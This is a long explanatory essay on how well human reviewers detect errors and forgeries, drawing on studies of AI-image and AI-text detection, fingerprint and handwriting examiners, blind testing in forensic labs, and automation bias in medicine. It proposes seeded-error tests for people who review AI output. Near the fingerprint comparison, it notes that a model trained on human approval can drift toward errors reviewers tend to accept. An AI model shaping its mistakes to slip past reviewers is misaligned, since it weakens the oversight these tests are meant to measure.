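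But training doesn't always make reviewers more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on the faults of image generators. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. Their d′ rose by 0.36, with no significant change in bias. The lesson included a few real photographs with blur and compression faults, to show that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake.

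Kamali and colleagues also asked the analysts how often they used generative AI. Before training, frequent users were right 72% of the time and rare users 68%, a negligible difference in groups of about ten. This may not contradict Russell's result, because Russell's frequent users had worked on the kind of material they had to judge, while people who often use AI tools haven't necessarily studied AI images.

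### Forgetting the signs, and signs that disappear

Trained reviewers can forget what to look for. When Geissler and colleagues retested people after two weeks, none of the five trained groups did significantly better than the untrained group. The group that had seen tips with pictures caught 68% of the fakes, against 64% for the untrained group. But DISCERN-AI's trainees still showed a benefit in a surprise test 20 days later. Gray and colleagues haven't retested their viewers, and Dawel's team is still working on making the benefit last.

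The skill can also become useless when the generator changes, even if the reviewer remembers it well. This is especially likely for skill in spotting visual faults. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* notes that these faults can disappear with a software update or a different prompt. An earlier study found that untrained super-recognisers could detect StyleGAN2 faces. With StyleGAN3 faces, they did no better than chance, which Gray and colleagues attribute to the better generator.

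Dawel and colleagues hope that overall impressions will stay useful for longer, because generators learn from huge collections of faces and tend to produce average-looking ones. But they have tested only StyleGAN faces, and DISCERN-AI's experiments used StyleGAN2, so neither training has yet been shown to work on a different kind of generator. A forger using a newer system can presumably ask for a plain, lopsided face. A fake of a particular person also has to copy that person's distinctive features, which makes the face look less average.

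Writing habits change as well, but some signs of machine authorship have survived into the newest models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested AI models as detectors in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The models also described OpenAI's writing as hedged and aphoristic, Claude's as dryly witty, and Gemini's as full of adjectives and clichés.

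These finer distinctions go out of date quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by its successor, K2.6. It attributed nearly all texts by the next version, K3, to Claude, perhaps because Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's output. Fable also named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A reviewer who has learned one model's habits should expect to relearn them with each release.

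No one seems to have published a repeat of Russell and colleagues' experiment with 2026 models, so we don't know whether frequent users can spot newer models' text as well as they spotted GPT-4o's. Even if they can, cost is now a reason to use a machine. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per reader for each article, or $10 for a vote of five. Desai and colleagues paid about $27 per thousand documents for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, or under three cents each.

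### Machine-written does not mean wrong

Recognising AI prose is useful when a text's origin is in doubt, as with a student's essay or a suspicious book review. Reviewers overseeing AI usually know the origin already. A doctor editing an AI-drafted discharge note, for example, gains nothing by recognising that a machine wrote it. If 100 of 1,000 such drafts contain errors, a perfect detector of machine prose would flag all 1,000. Its catch rate and false-alarm rate for errors would both be 100%, giving a d′ of zero, which means it could not distinguish drafts with errors from those without.

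Russell and colleagues didn't study factual accuracy, so their d′ of 3.3 doesn't measure how many mistakes the frequent users would find. Correctly identifying text as machine-written also doesn't establish where its content came from. Desai and colleagues score prose and ideas separately because people often have a model polish what they wanted to say.

This familiarity helps with oversight when it includes knowing how a system tends to go wrong. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini tended to invent named sources and quotations for news articles, while OpenAI's models more often pointed out gaps in the evidence. An editor who knows this would check Gemini's quotations first. The frequent chatbot users noticed that every expert spoke alike, which gave them a reason to check whether the experts had actually said those things.

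## Testing reviewers: methods and results from forensic science

The studies of radiologists and of people reading chatbot text showed that experience and confidence are poor predictors of how well someone will review. To measure how well its reviewers do, an organisation has to test them on items whose faults it already knows. Forensic scientists have run large tests of this kind on fingerprint examiners, whose evidence can send people to prison.

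Much of this work goes back to a mistaken fingerprint match. In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an American, after matching a fingerprint from the investigation of the Madrid train bombings to his. Mayfield had no connection with the attacks. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), an FBI committee then recommended testing how accurate examiners are.

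### How examiners compare fingerprints

The ridges on a fingertip leave traces of sweat and oil on whatever the finger touches. A print that someone leaves by accident, for example at a crime scene, is a latent print, and it is often smudged, distorted or incomplete. An exemplar is a cleaner print that police take from a known person. A fingerprint examiner has to decide whether the two prints came from the same finger.

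Examiners first look at the latent print alone. If it has too little detail, they record it as having no value and stop. Otherwise they compare its ridges with those of the exemplar and reach one of three conclusions: identification (same finger), exclusion (different fingers) or inconclusive. A second examiner may then verify the result. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, point out that this procedure doesn't specify how many features must agree for an identification, so each examiner uses their own judgement.

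A black-box study scores examiners' conclusions against the truth without studying how they reached them. Researchers collect prints from known people, assemble some pairs that match and some that don't, and send each examiner a mixture. Some latent prints have no match in the set, so examiners can't work out answers by elimination.

In a fingerprint test, a print from the wrong person is the equivalent of a forgery. A false identification (which forensic scientists call a false positive) is therefore like accepting a forgery, and a false exclusion (a false negative) is like mistaking a genuine item for a forgery.

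### The 2011 and 2022 tests

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the first large test of fingerprint examiners. Each of 169 examiners judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The researchers made the non-matching pairs difficult by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for similar prints.

The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, a rate of 0.1%. They made false exclusions far more often, in 7.5% of comparisons of matching pairs, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. Both rates leave out latent prints that the examiner considered too poor to support an identification.

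The test produced six false identifications, and no two examiners made the same one. Ulery and colleagues concluded that a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would have caught all six. The test had no verification step, so they inferred this from different examiners' answers to the same pairs.

A second opinion is less effective against false exclusions. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the matching pairs they saw, including those with poor latent prints. If two examiners' mistakes were unrelated, both would exclude the same matching pair about 0.3% of the time. The researchers estimated a higher rate, 0.85%, because some pairs mislead many examiners. For example, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded a matching pair with a badly distorted exemplar. An organisation that assigns two reviewers to each AI output should expect the same problem, since an error that misleads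 one reviewer may well mislead the other.

Examiners also repeat some of their own mistakes. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 fingerprint examiners after about seven months (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). The examiners repeated about 90% of their identifications and exclusions. They repeated none of their false identifications but 30% of their false exclusions.

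By 2022 the FBI had a better search system and a database of about 128 million people, according to the draft instructions for a new test, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*. A larger database is more likely to contain a stranger's print that resembles the latent one, so the researchers wanted to know whether examiners were making more false identifications. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (2025), Hicklin and colleagues reported 14,224 responses from 156 examiners, each assigned 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs.

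The table shows each kind of answer as a share of all responses. Some of the 2011 figures are approximate because they combine published percentages.

| Answer | 2011 study | 2022 test |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching pairs** | | |
| Identification (correct) | 32% | 62.6% |
| Exclusion (wrong) | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Inconclusive | 33% | 17.5% |
| No value | 29% | 15.8% |
| **Non-matching pairs** | | |
| Exclusion (correct) | 71% | 69.8% |
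| Identification (wrong) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Inconclusive | 19% | 12.9% |
| No value | 10% | 17.2% |

Examiners' false-exclusion rate was 5.3% of all responses in 2011 and 4.2% in 2022, counting responses where the examiner made no comparison. The well-known 2011 figure of 7.5% is calculated differently, so comparing it with the 4.2% makes the improvement look larger than it was. The prints also differed, so even the small improvement may not reflect greater skill.

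Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had led to more false identifications. One participant made most of the false identifications in the 2022 test, so the 0.2% average overstates how often the other 155 made them. An average error rate for a team reviewing AI output could likewise hide one person who approves almost anything.

Even specialists misread these rates. The 0.1% is the share of non-matching comparisons that examiners wrongly declared a match, but the National Institute of Justice article describes it as the share of declared matches that were wrong. In the 2011 test, about 0.2% of identifications and about 11% of exclusions were wrong. These two shares depend on how many of the test pairs matched, just as the residual error rate in AI review depends on how many outputs were wrong to begin with.

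As in the larger X-ray studies, length of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy in the 2011 study. One reason may be that examiners rarely find out about their mistakes. In a survey, 65% of the participants said they weren't aware of having made a false exclusion since their training.

### What to do with "inconclusive"

The published error rates do not count inconclusive answers as errors. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 wrong AI answers, flags 60, approves 10 and marks 30 "not sure". The miss rate is 10% if the "not sure" responses count as correct, 14% (10 out of 70) if they are left out, and 40% if they count as wrong.

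The choice matters as much in the 2011 study. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) gives the number of inconclusive answers, which allows the error rates to be recalculated in all three ways:

| Error in the 2011 study | Inconclusive counted as correct | Left out | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identification | 0.15% | 0.17% | 11% |
| False exclusion | 7.5% | 11% | 39% |

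The examiners' apparent response bias also depends on what counts as a flag. If any answer other than an identification counts, they caught 99.9% of the non-matching prints and wrongly flagged 39% of the matching ones. That gives a d′ of about 3.3 and a c of about −1.3, a strong bias towards flagging. If only an exclusion counts, d′ is about 2.6 and c is 0.1, which is almost neutral.

Examiners reasonably object to treating every inconclusive answer as a mistake, because a smudged print may not contain enough information for anyone to decide, and forcing a decision would produce more false identifications. But counting inconclusive answers as correct rewards people for avoiding decisions. One examiner in 2011 made no false exclusions, but correctly excluded only 5% of the non-matching pairs. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) traces the practice to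 the late 1990s, when a major supplier of forensic tests stopped treating inconclusive answers as errors, apparently in part because error rates in firearms work were high.

Examiners also differ in how much evidence they want before they decide. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the variation between examiners to these personal thresholds. In AI review, a "not sure" answer should count as a flag if a colleague then checks the item, but as an approval if the item is released anyway.

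### Volunteers, missing answers and easy items

Khan and Carriquiry argue that courts shouldn't treat black-box results as error rates for a whole profession. As far as they know, every such study has relied on volunteers, who may be better than average. One FBI study of firearms examiners also accepted only members of a professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories. Khan and Carriquiry checked the CVs of 60 firearms experts who had testified in court, and only 38% both belonged to the association and worked for a public employer.

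Ulery and colleagues had already acknowledged that their sample wasn't representative. They pointed out that nobody has a list of all US fingerprint examiners from which to draw a random sample, and that some employers had required their staff to take part. These points explain the problem but don't fix it. A company testing its own AI reviewers has an easier task because it can test all of them.

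Missing answers are a more serious worry, because if examiners skip the pairs they would have got wrong, the published error rate is too low. In a study of palm prints, 328 examiners enrolled, but only 185 gave a conclusion on any non-matching pair, and those 185 gave no conclusion on 37% of their non-matching pairs. Researchers who run these studies usually explain the gaps by saying that examiners are busy, but Khan and Carriquiry respond that a busy examiner may do the easy pairs first.

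They offer some evidence for this in the palm-print data. Examiners with foreign employers made half of the false identifications and were more likely than the others to leave most of their answers blank. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories, another group with a somewhat higher error rate, were also more likely to leave most of their answers blank. But two other groups with higher error rates were no more likely to do so, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

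The 2022 test reduced this problem by preventing examiners from picking out the easy pairs. They couldn't skip pairs or change their order, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. They could still stop early, and about 9% of the assigned answers are missing.

Critics and defenders also disagree about whether the items are too easy. Quigley-McBride and Blackall argue that prints in these studies tend to be better than those from real crime scenes, and that examiners know researchers will score them. The National Institute of Justice argues that the 2011 researchers chose hard pairs on purpose, so the error rates are an upper limit for real casework. Most participants who answered a survey thought the prints were representative.

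Hard pairs raise the error rate, but knowing about the test probably lowers it, so the claim that the measured rate is an upper limit is too strong. When examiners know they are being tested, nobody can tell from the results which effect is larger.

### Professional face matchers and forged signatures

Fingerprint examiners are clearly better than untrained people at their task, but this isn't true of every profession that involves comparing things. White, Towler and Kemp reviewed 29 tests of professional face matchers in *Understanding professional expertise in unfamiliar face matching* (2021) and found that the professionals had no advantage over novices in 12 of them.

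In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues found that Australian passport officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. The officers did no better than students, and longer-serving officers did no better than newer ones.

Trained facial examiners, who compare faces in detail for criminal cases, do much better. Phillips, Yates and colleagues tested 57 of them on 20 very difficult pairs of faces (*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, 2018). The median area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) was 0.93 for the facial examiners and 0.68 for students. Fingerprint examiners scored 0.76, so their skill carried over only in part. The facial examiners had up to three months and could use their usual tools, whereas passport officers have to decide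 quickly. The facial examiners' result may therefore reflect a careful method as well as perceptual skill.

None of these tests used material made to deceive the examiner. A handwriting study comes closer. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) tested 86 document examiners, who wrongly attributed 3.1% of non-matching samples to the same writer. The rate was 2.5% when the writers weren't twins and 8.7% when they were, though twins who write alike aren't trying to imitate each other's writing.

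Signature forgery is the closest forensic parallel to forgery by an AI system. In *Forensic handwriting examiners' expertise for signature comparison* (2002), Sita, Found and Rogers asked document examiners and untrained people to judge whether each of 150 signatures was genuine or an imitation. The examiners were wrong in 3.4% of their opinions and the untrained people in 19.3%. But the examiners gave more inconclusive answers, so part of their lower error rate came from declining to decide. Again, years of practice made no significant difference.

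Kam, Gummadidala and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately in *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (2001). Examiners accepted 0.49% of the forgeries as genuine, while untrained people accepted 6.47%. Examiners rejected 7.05% of the genuine signatures, while untrained people rejected 26.1%. So expertise can help people catch deliberate imitations, at least when the forger is human and the examiner has several genuine signatures for comparison. Kramer and colleagues' untrained viewers did far worse with machine-generated photographs of celebrities, even with two real ones beside them.

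### Tests that examiners don't know about

Accredited forensic laboratories must give their examiners proficiency tests, which use items whose true answers the tester knows. In most of these tests, the examiners know they are being tested. Even if nobody tells them, the packaging and paperwork usually make it obvious, so they may take more care than they do in routine work. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on samples disguised as routine work than on announced ones.

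Hundl and colleagues work at or with the Houston Forensic Science Center, which has slipped mock cases into its casework since 2015. A separate quality division invents a suspect, a crime and an address, prepares the evidence and sends it through the police property room. For fingerprint cases, staff leave their own prints on an object, and the local search database holds their reference prints under false names. By 2018 the laboratory aimed for mock cases to make up about 5% of its monthly work.

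Between 2015 and 2018, examiners completed 901 mock cases and recognised only 51 of them as tests. Small details gave them away, such as forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold it. An examiner who recognises a test gets a Starbucks gift card and explains how they spotted it, which helps the quality division make better mock cases. A wrong guess costs the examiner a dollar.

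Hundl and colleagues report that all 901 cases were satisfactory, but a "satisfactory" case could include a missed match. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), from CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, describes 376 prints that Houston inserted into 144 mock fingerprint cases. The examiners made no false identifications, but in 41% of cases they reported no match although the person's exemplar was in the database. Nearly always, this was because the search software hadn't listed the right person as a candidate. When it had, the examiners made only two false exclusions. The laboratory's rules counted a missed match as satisfactory if the right person wasn't on the list.

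A normal black-box study would have missed this weakness, because researchers give examiners the right exemplar. The same could happen in AI review. A lawyer may be very good at spotting a misquotation when the original judgment is on the screen, but still approve it if the firm's search tool doesn't find the original.

Inconclusive answers were also a problem in Houston's firearms tests. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 mock cases in which examiners compared bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. The examiners declared no false matches or false exclusions, but they answered "inconclusive" in 31% of comparisons where the gun was the same and 74% where it was different.

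Neuman and colleagues compare an inconclusive answer to the detection limit of a chemical test and don't count it as an error. They also deliberately chose some difficult evidence, such as bullets from guns that mark them poorly. That is a reasonable defence of the individual examiners. But if a suspect's gun didn't fire the bullet, examiners would have failed to say so about three times in four, and an error rate of zero doesn't show this.

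### Seeding errors in AI output

An organisation can test its AI reviewers in much the same way, by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real items. The best ones are mistakes that the model actually made and somebody caught later, because invented ones may be of a kind the model never produces. To make more, the tester can take outputs that specialists have verified and change one thing in each, such as a dose, a citation or a line of code. Some of the seeded errors should be omissions, which reviewers are especially likely to overlook.

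The altered passage has to read like the rest of the output. A human-written sentence in a page of chatbot prose could stand out to a frequent chatbot user, as neat handwriting did to Houston's analysts. The tester can ask the model to rewrite the passage while keeping the error, then check that the error is still there.

The errors should also range from easy to hard. EduPanel's reviewers caught the largest errors in the AI's scores nearly twice as often as the smallest, so their average detection rate depended heavily on the mix of errors the researchers chose. Houston's examiners likewise reached the correct conclusion for 68% of the prints that software had graded "good" for image quality and 31% of those it had graded "ugly". For AI output, the tester could grade each error's difficulty by showing it to a few people outside the review team and counting how many notice it.

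Someone outside the review team should then add the seeded items to the ordinary queue. Reviewers can know that the programme exists, as Houston's do, without knowing which items are tests. They should record a verdict before reporting a suspected test, or they may flag an item because it looks planted rather than because they found the error.

Errors planted to test reviewers must not end up in real use. Houston limits its mock fingerprint cases to minor crimes, because examiners search prints from those crimes only in the local database. An organisation that plants a wrong dose in a discharge note needs a system that stops the note from reaching the patient, even if the reviewer approves it. If reviewers' verdicts also train the model, the planted items should stay out of the training data.

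The results are useful only if the tester scores each type of error separately. A reviewer who catches 95% of invented references and 20% of missing allergies would score 57.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, which describes neither ability. To measure false alarms, the tester also needs to include error-free outputs, verified as carefully as those with planted errors. The tester should record "not sure" answers separately from right and wrong ones.

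Reviewers need a new test when the model changes, because the new model may make different mistakes. Seeded errors from the old model would then measure whether reviewers can find mistakes that have become rare, not whether they can find the new ones.

### How many seeded errors are enough

A perfect score on a short test proves little. Suppose a reviewer misses a share *p* of errors of a certain type. The chance of catching all *n* seeded errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

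(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good once *n* is above about 30.

| Seeded errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so 99 catches out of 100 are compatible with a miss rate of nearly 5%.

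Houston's 901 satisfactory cases suggest a failure rate below about 0.3% by the laboratory's own standard. But the cases cover several kinds of work, and only ten were in digital forensics, where the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Houston's firearms examiners made no false match in 143 comparisons of evidence from different guns, which would put the limit at about 2% if the comparisons were independent. But they came from at most 51 cases, and comparisons within a case often involved the same guns and the same two examiners. Treating each case as a single test raises the limit to about 6%. For the same reason, ten errors planted in one long AI report count as fewer independent tests than one error planted in each of ten reports.

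A tester who wants 100 seeded errors for each of three error types at three levels of difficulty needs 900. A team that reviews 1,000 outputs a week and seeds an error in 5% of them would take 18 weeks. Cursor, for example, can replace its coding agent every five hours, so the AI may change before the test ends. Seeding a larger share of outputs would shorten the test, but may make reviewers look for errors more carefully than they normally would. For most organisations, it makes sense to test the one or two most harmful types of error thoroughly and accept a rough estimate for the rest.

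### Where the comparison with fingerprints breaks down

A burglar's fingerprint may be smudged or happen to resemble a stranger's, but the burglar didn't shape it to get past an examiner. A model trained on people's approval, by contrast, can come to make more of the mistakes people tend to accept, so its remaining errors may be harder to spot than a random sample of errors.

This also makes a second reviewer less valuable. No two examiners made the same false identification in either fingerprint test, because these errors were individual lapses. But training an AI on the approval of many people favours mistakes that most of them would accept, so a second reviewer is more likely to miss what the first missed. The false exclusions are therefore a better guide to AI review, since 15% of those in the 2022 test were reproduced by another examiner.

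Fingerprint examiners also have an exemplar to compare against. They only have to decide whether two images agree, and the answer doesn't depend on what else they know. Someone checking a chatbot's summary of a legal dispute may have no correct summary for comparison, and may have to find the judgment, read it and work out what the summary should say. A reviewer of AI output who has the source document open is in a position more like the fingerprint examiner's, but a low error rate in fingerprint work is no evidence about reviewers who don't have the source.

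Finally, researchers know the right answer to every fingerprint pair because they took the prints themselves, but someone testing reviewers of AI output can plant only errors that somebody knows how to recognise. If a model makes a kind of mistake that nobody in the organisation understands, the test will not include it and reviewers will not flag it, so the measured catch rate will be too high.

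## Setting up the review: warnings, machine suggestions and rare errors

A seeded test shows how well a reviewer does under its own conditions. The same person can do far better or worse if the organisation changes what they see first, what they expect to find or who will ask about their decision afterwards. For example, most radiologists in Tordjman's study reported no fake X-rays until the researchers warned them.

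### When the machine answers first

People who review AI output usually see the machine's answer from the start. To test how this affects radiologists, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 of them to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

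| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which also says the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. In the forged X-ray studies, by contrast, years of experience predicted very little. The very experienced group here had only five people, which is a weak basis for any conclusion.

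The table exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions. Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions, so the comparison is with readings made with right suggestions, which presumably raised accuracy. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very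 experienced readers.

Training in AI didn't protect a group of doctors in Pakistan from over-relying on it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

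For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. These physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the whole gap came from the other three patients, for whom the errors lowered accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points. Here too, the comparison is between bad and good advice, since every physician had access to recommendations.

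The format of a wrong answer may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases to 101 US radiologists. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a bare answer, as a ranked list of five possibilities or with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 25–31% of the time with the bare answer and 30% with the reasoning, but 63–80% with the ranked list. Doctors normally think through a case by listing possibilities, which may have made the list more persuasive.

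But GPT-4 made different mistakes in the three formats, so the radiologists didn't all face the same errors. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, that advantage was no longer significant.

A reviewer can also read the evidence correctly and still follow a wrong machine suggestion. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had categorized a breast image correctly changed the patient's treatment plan to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time.

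*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the clinical evidence, finds, however, that the strongest trials of machine suggestions show a benefit. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with almost 106,000 participants, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies, including the one by Dratsch.

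*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Both come from the same image, so a misleading shadow can cause the same error in both, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readings. Telling these radiologists to be more sceptical would move their cut-off (c) in the wrong direction. They would gain more from knowing which predictions to doubt, which would raise their sensitivity (d′).

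### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers in the UK plenty of time to check GPT-4's answers, which ought to help them catch errors. Each freelancer answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability.

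GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants answered 74% correctly after their research. A second group, which also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, scored 73%. A participant who accepted every answer without doing research would have matched GPT-4's score and saved about 16 hours of work.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. One participant who found nothing to dispute a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

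That reasoning is reasonable in principle, because an answer that survives a good search is more likely to be right. But if these searches had been good at exposing errors, average confidence in wrong answers would have fallen. Instead it rose, though less than confidence in right answers, so the research gave participants some useful information. GPT-4's list of questions was a poor guide, as specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer on the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly.

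An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in 2022, had looked more hopeful for scalable oversight. People working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). People did best when they asked it nothing. Recchia's team suggests that many people answered by themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot.

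This strategy can score higher than either the person or the chatbot alone without anyone catching a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the chatbot is right on 70% of the other 60. Together they score 82, but the person catches none of the chatbot's 18 mistakes on those 60 questions. As chatbots improve, people know the answers to a smaller share of the questions where a chatbot might need correcting.

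The reanalysis is only indirect evidence, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard, and would get more of those wrong anyway. On a second test, about long stories that people had no time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference. People could seldom have known those answers beforehand, so the strategy would have been of little use.

Recchia and colleagues say that confirmation bias may be weaker when the judges are experts. A surgeon has better grounds than a freelancer for doubting a wrong answer about surgery, and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions better than the others. But Digital Health Insights describes an experiment by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors were no better than laypeople at noticing an AI system's classification errors, and overlooked evidence that a treatment had no effect.

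### A strict grade from a machine

Teachers have all the expertise they need to mark schoolwork. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 for teachers who saw four right answers and 2 for those who saw one. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

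When the suggested grade was too low, teachers ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average if they believed the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they believed it came from an AI. When adjusted for differences between the teachers, the gap was 22% larger with the AI label. When the suggested grade was too high, the label made no significant difference, though teachers were further off in both groups (1.9 and 1.8 points).

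So the AI label lowered a strictly marked student's grade by another 0.2 to 0.3 points. This effect is small compared with the teachers' general failure to correct a grade they could have worked out by counting. Real marking has no answer key printed beside the work, and Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty and fatigue could make teachers rely on the AI either more or less.

The researchers think that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. The support for this is shaky, because teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grade, and the paper reports those ratings inconsistently. Its analysis of the mechanism links the AI label to higher perceived ability, but elsewhere it reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, even when the grade was harsh.

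Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who were confident with technology deferred most to harsh AI grades. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give no reason to choose reviewers for their confidence with technology.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2014 Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found that people comparing pairs of face photographs missed a larger share of the mismatches when mismatches made up 10% of the test than when they made up half. A second look at the pairs didn't remove the effect. In 2021 Bethany Growns and Jeff Kukucka found that people comparing fingerprints also wrongly declare more matches when most of the pairs they see do match.

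Part of the effect could come from a sensible change of cut-off. Take the careful reviewer from the first worked example, with a d′ of 2.12, and suppose this person wants to get as many verdicts right as possible. On the standard signal detection model, the best cut-off is

c = ln[(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] ÷ d′

| Base rate of errors | Best c | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
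| 50% | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 51% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.2 | 13% | under 0.1% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling bad items from good in every row. When only one item in 100 is bad, most of the items that look suspicious are fine, so a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible will pass nearly all of them. An organisation that judges reviewers by percent correct therefore encourages them to miss rare errors.

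Real reviewers don't calculate a cut-off, and they may also pay less attention, which lowers d′. Lehle and Kaesmayr argue that people watching a machine become less vigilant when it is very reliable, which is also when automation is attractive.

Most of the experiments on forged photographs, voices and X-rays used large shares of fakes, often half, so their catch rates are probably too high for a reviewer who meets one forgery a month. Sorting the work can also change the base rate. If a hospital uses AI to put high-risk scans in a separate pile, radiologists reading that pile see more cancers than usual, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this may shift their cut-off without their noticing. The cut-off of whoever reads the low-risk pile could shift in the opposite direction.

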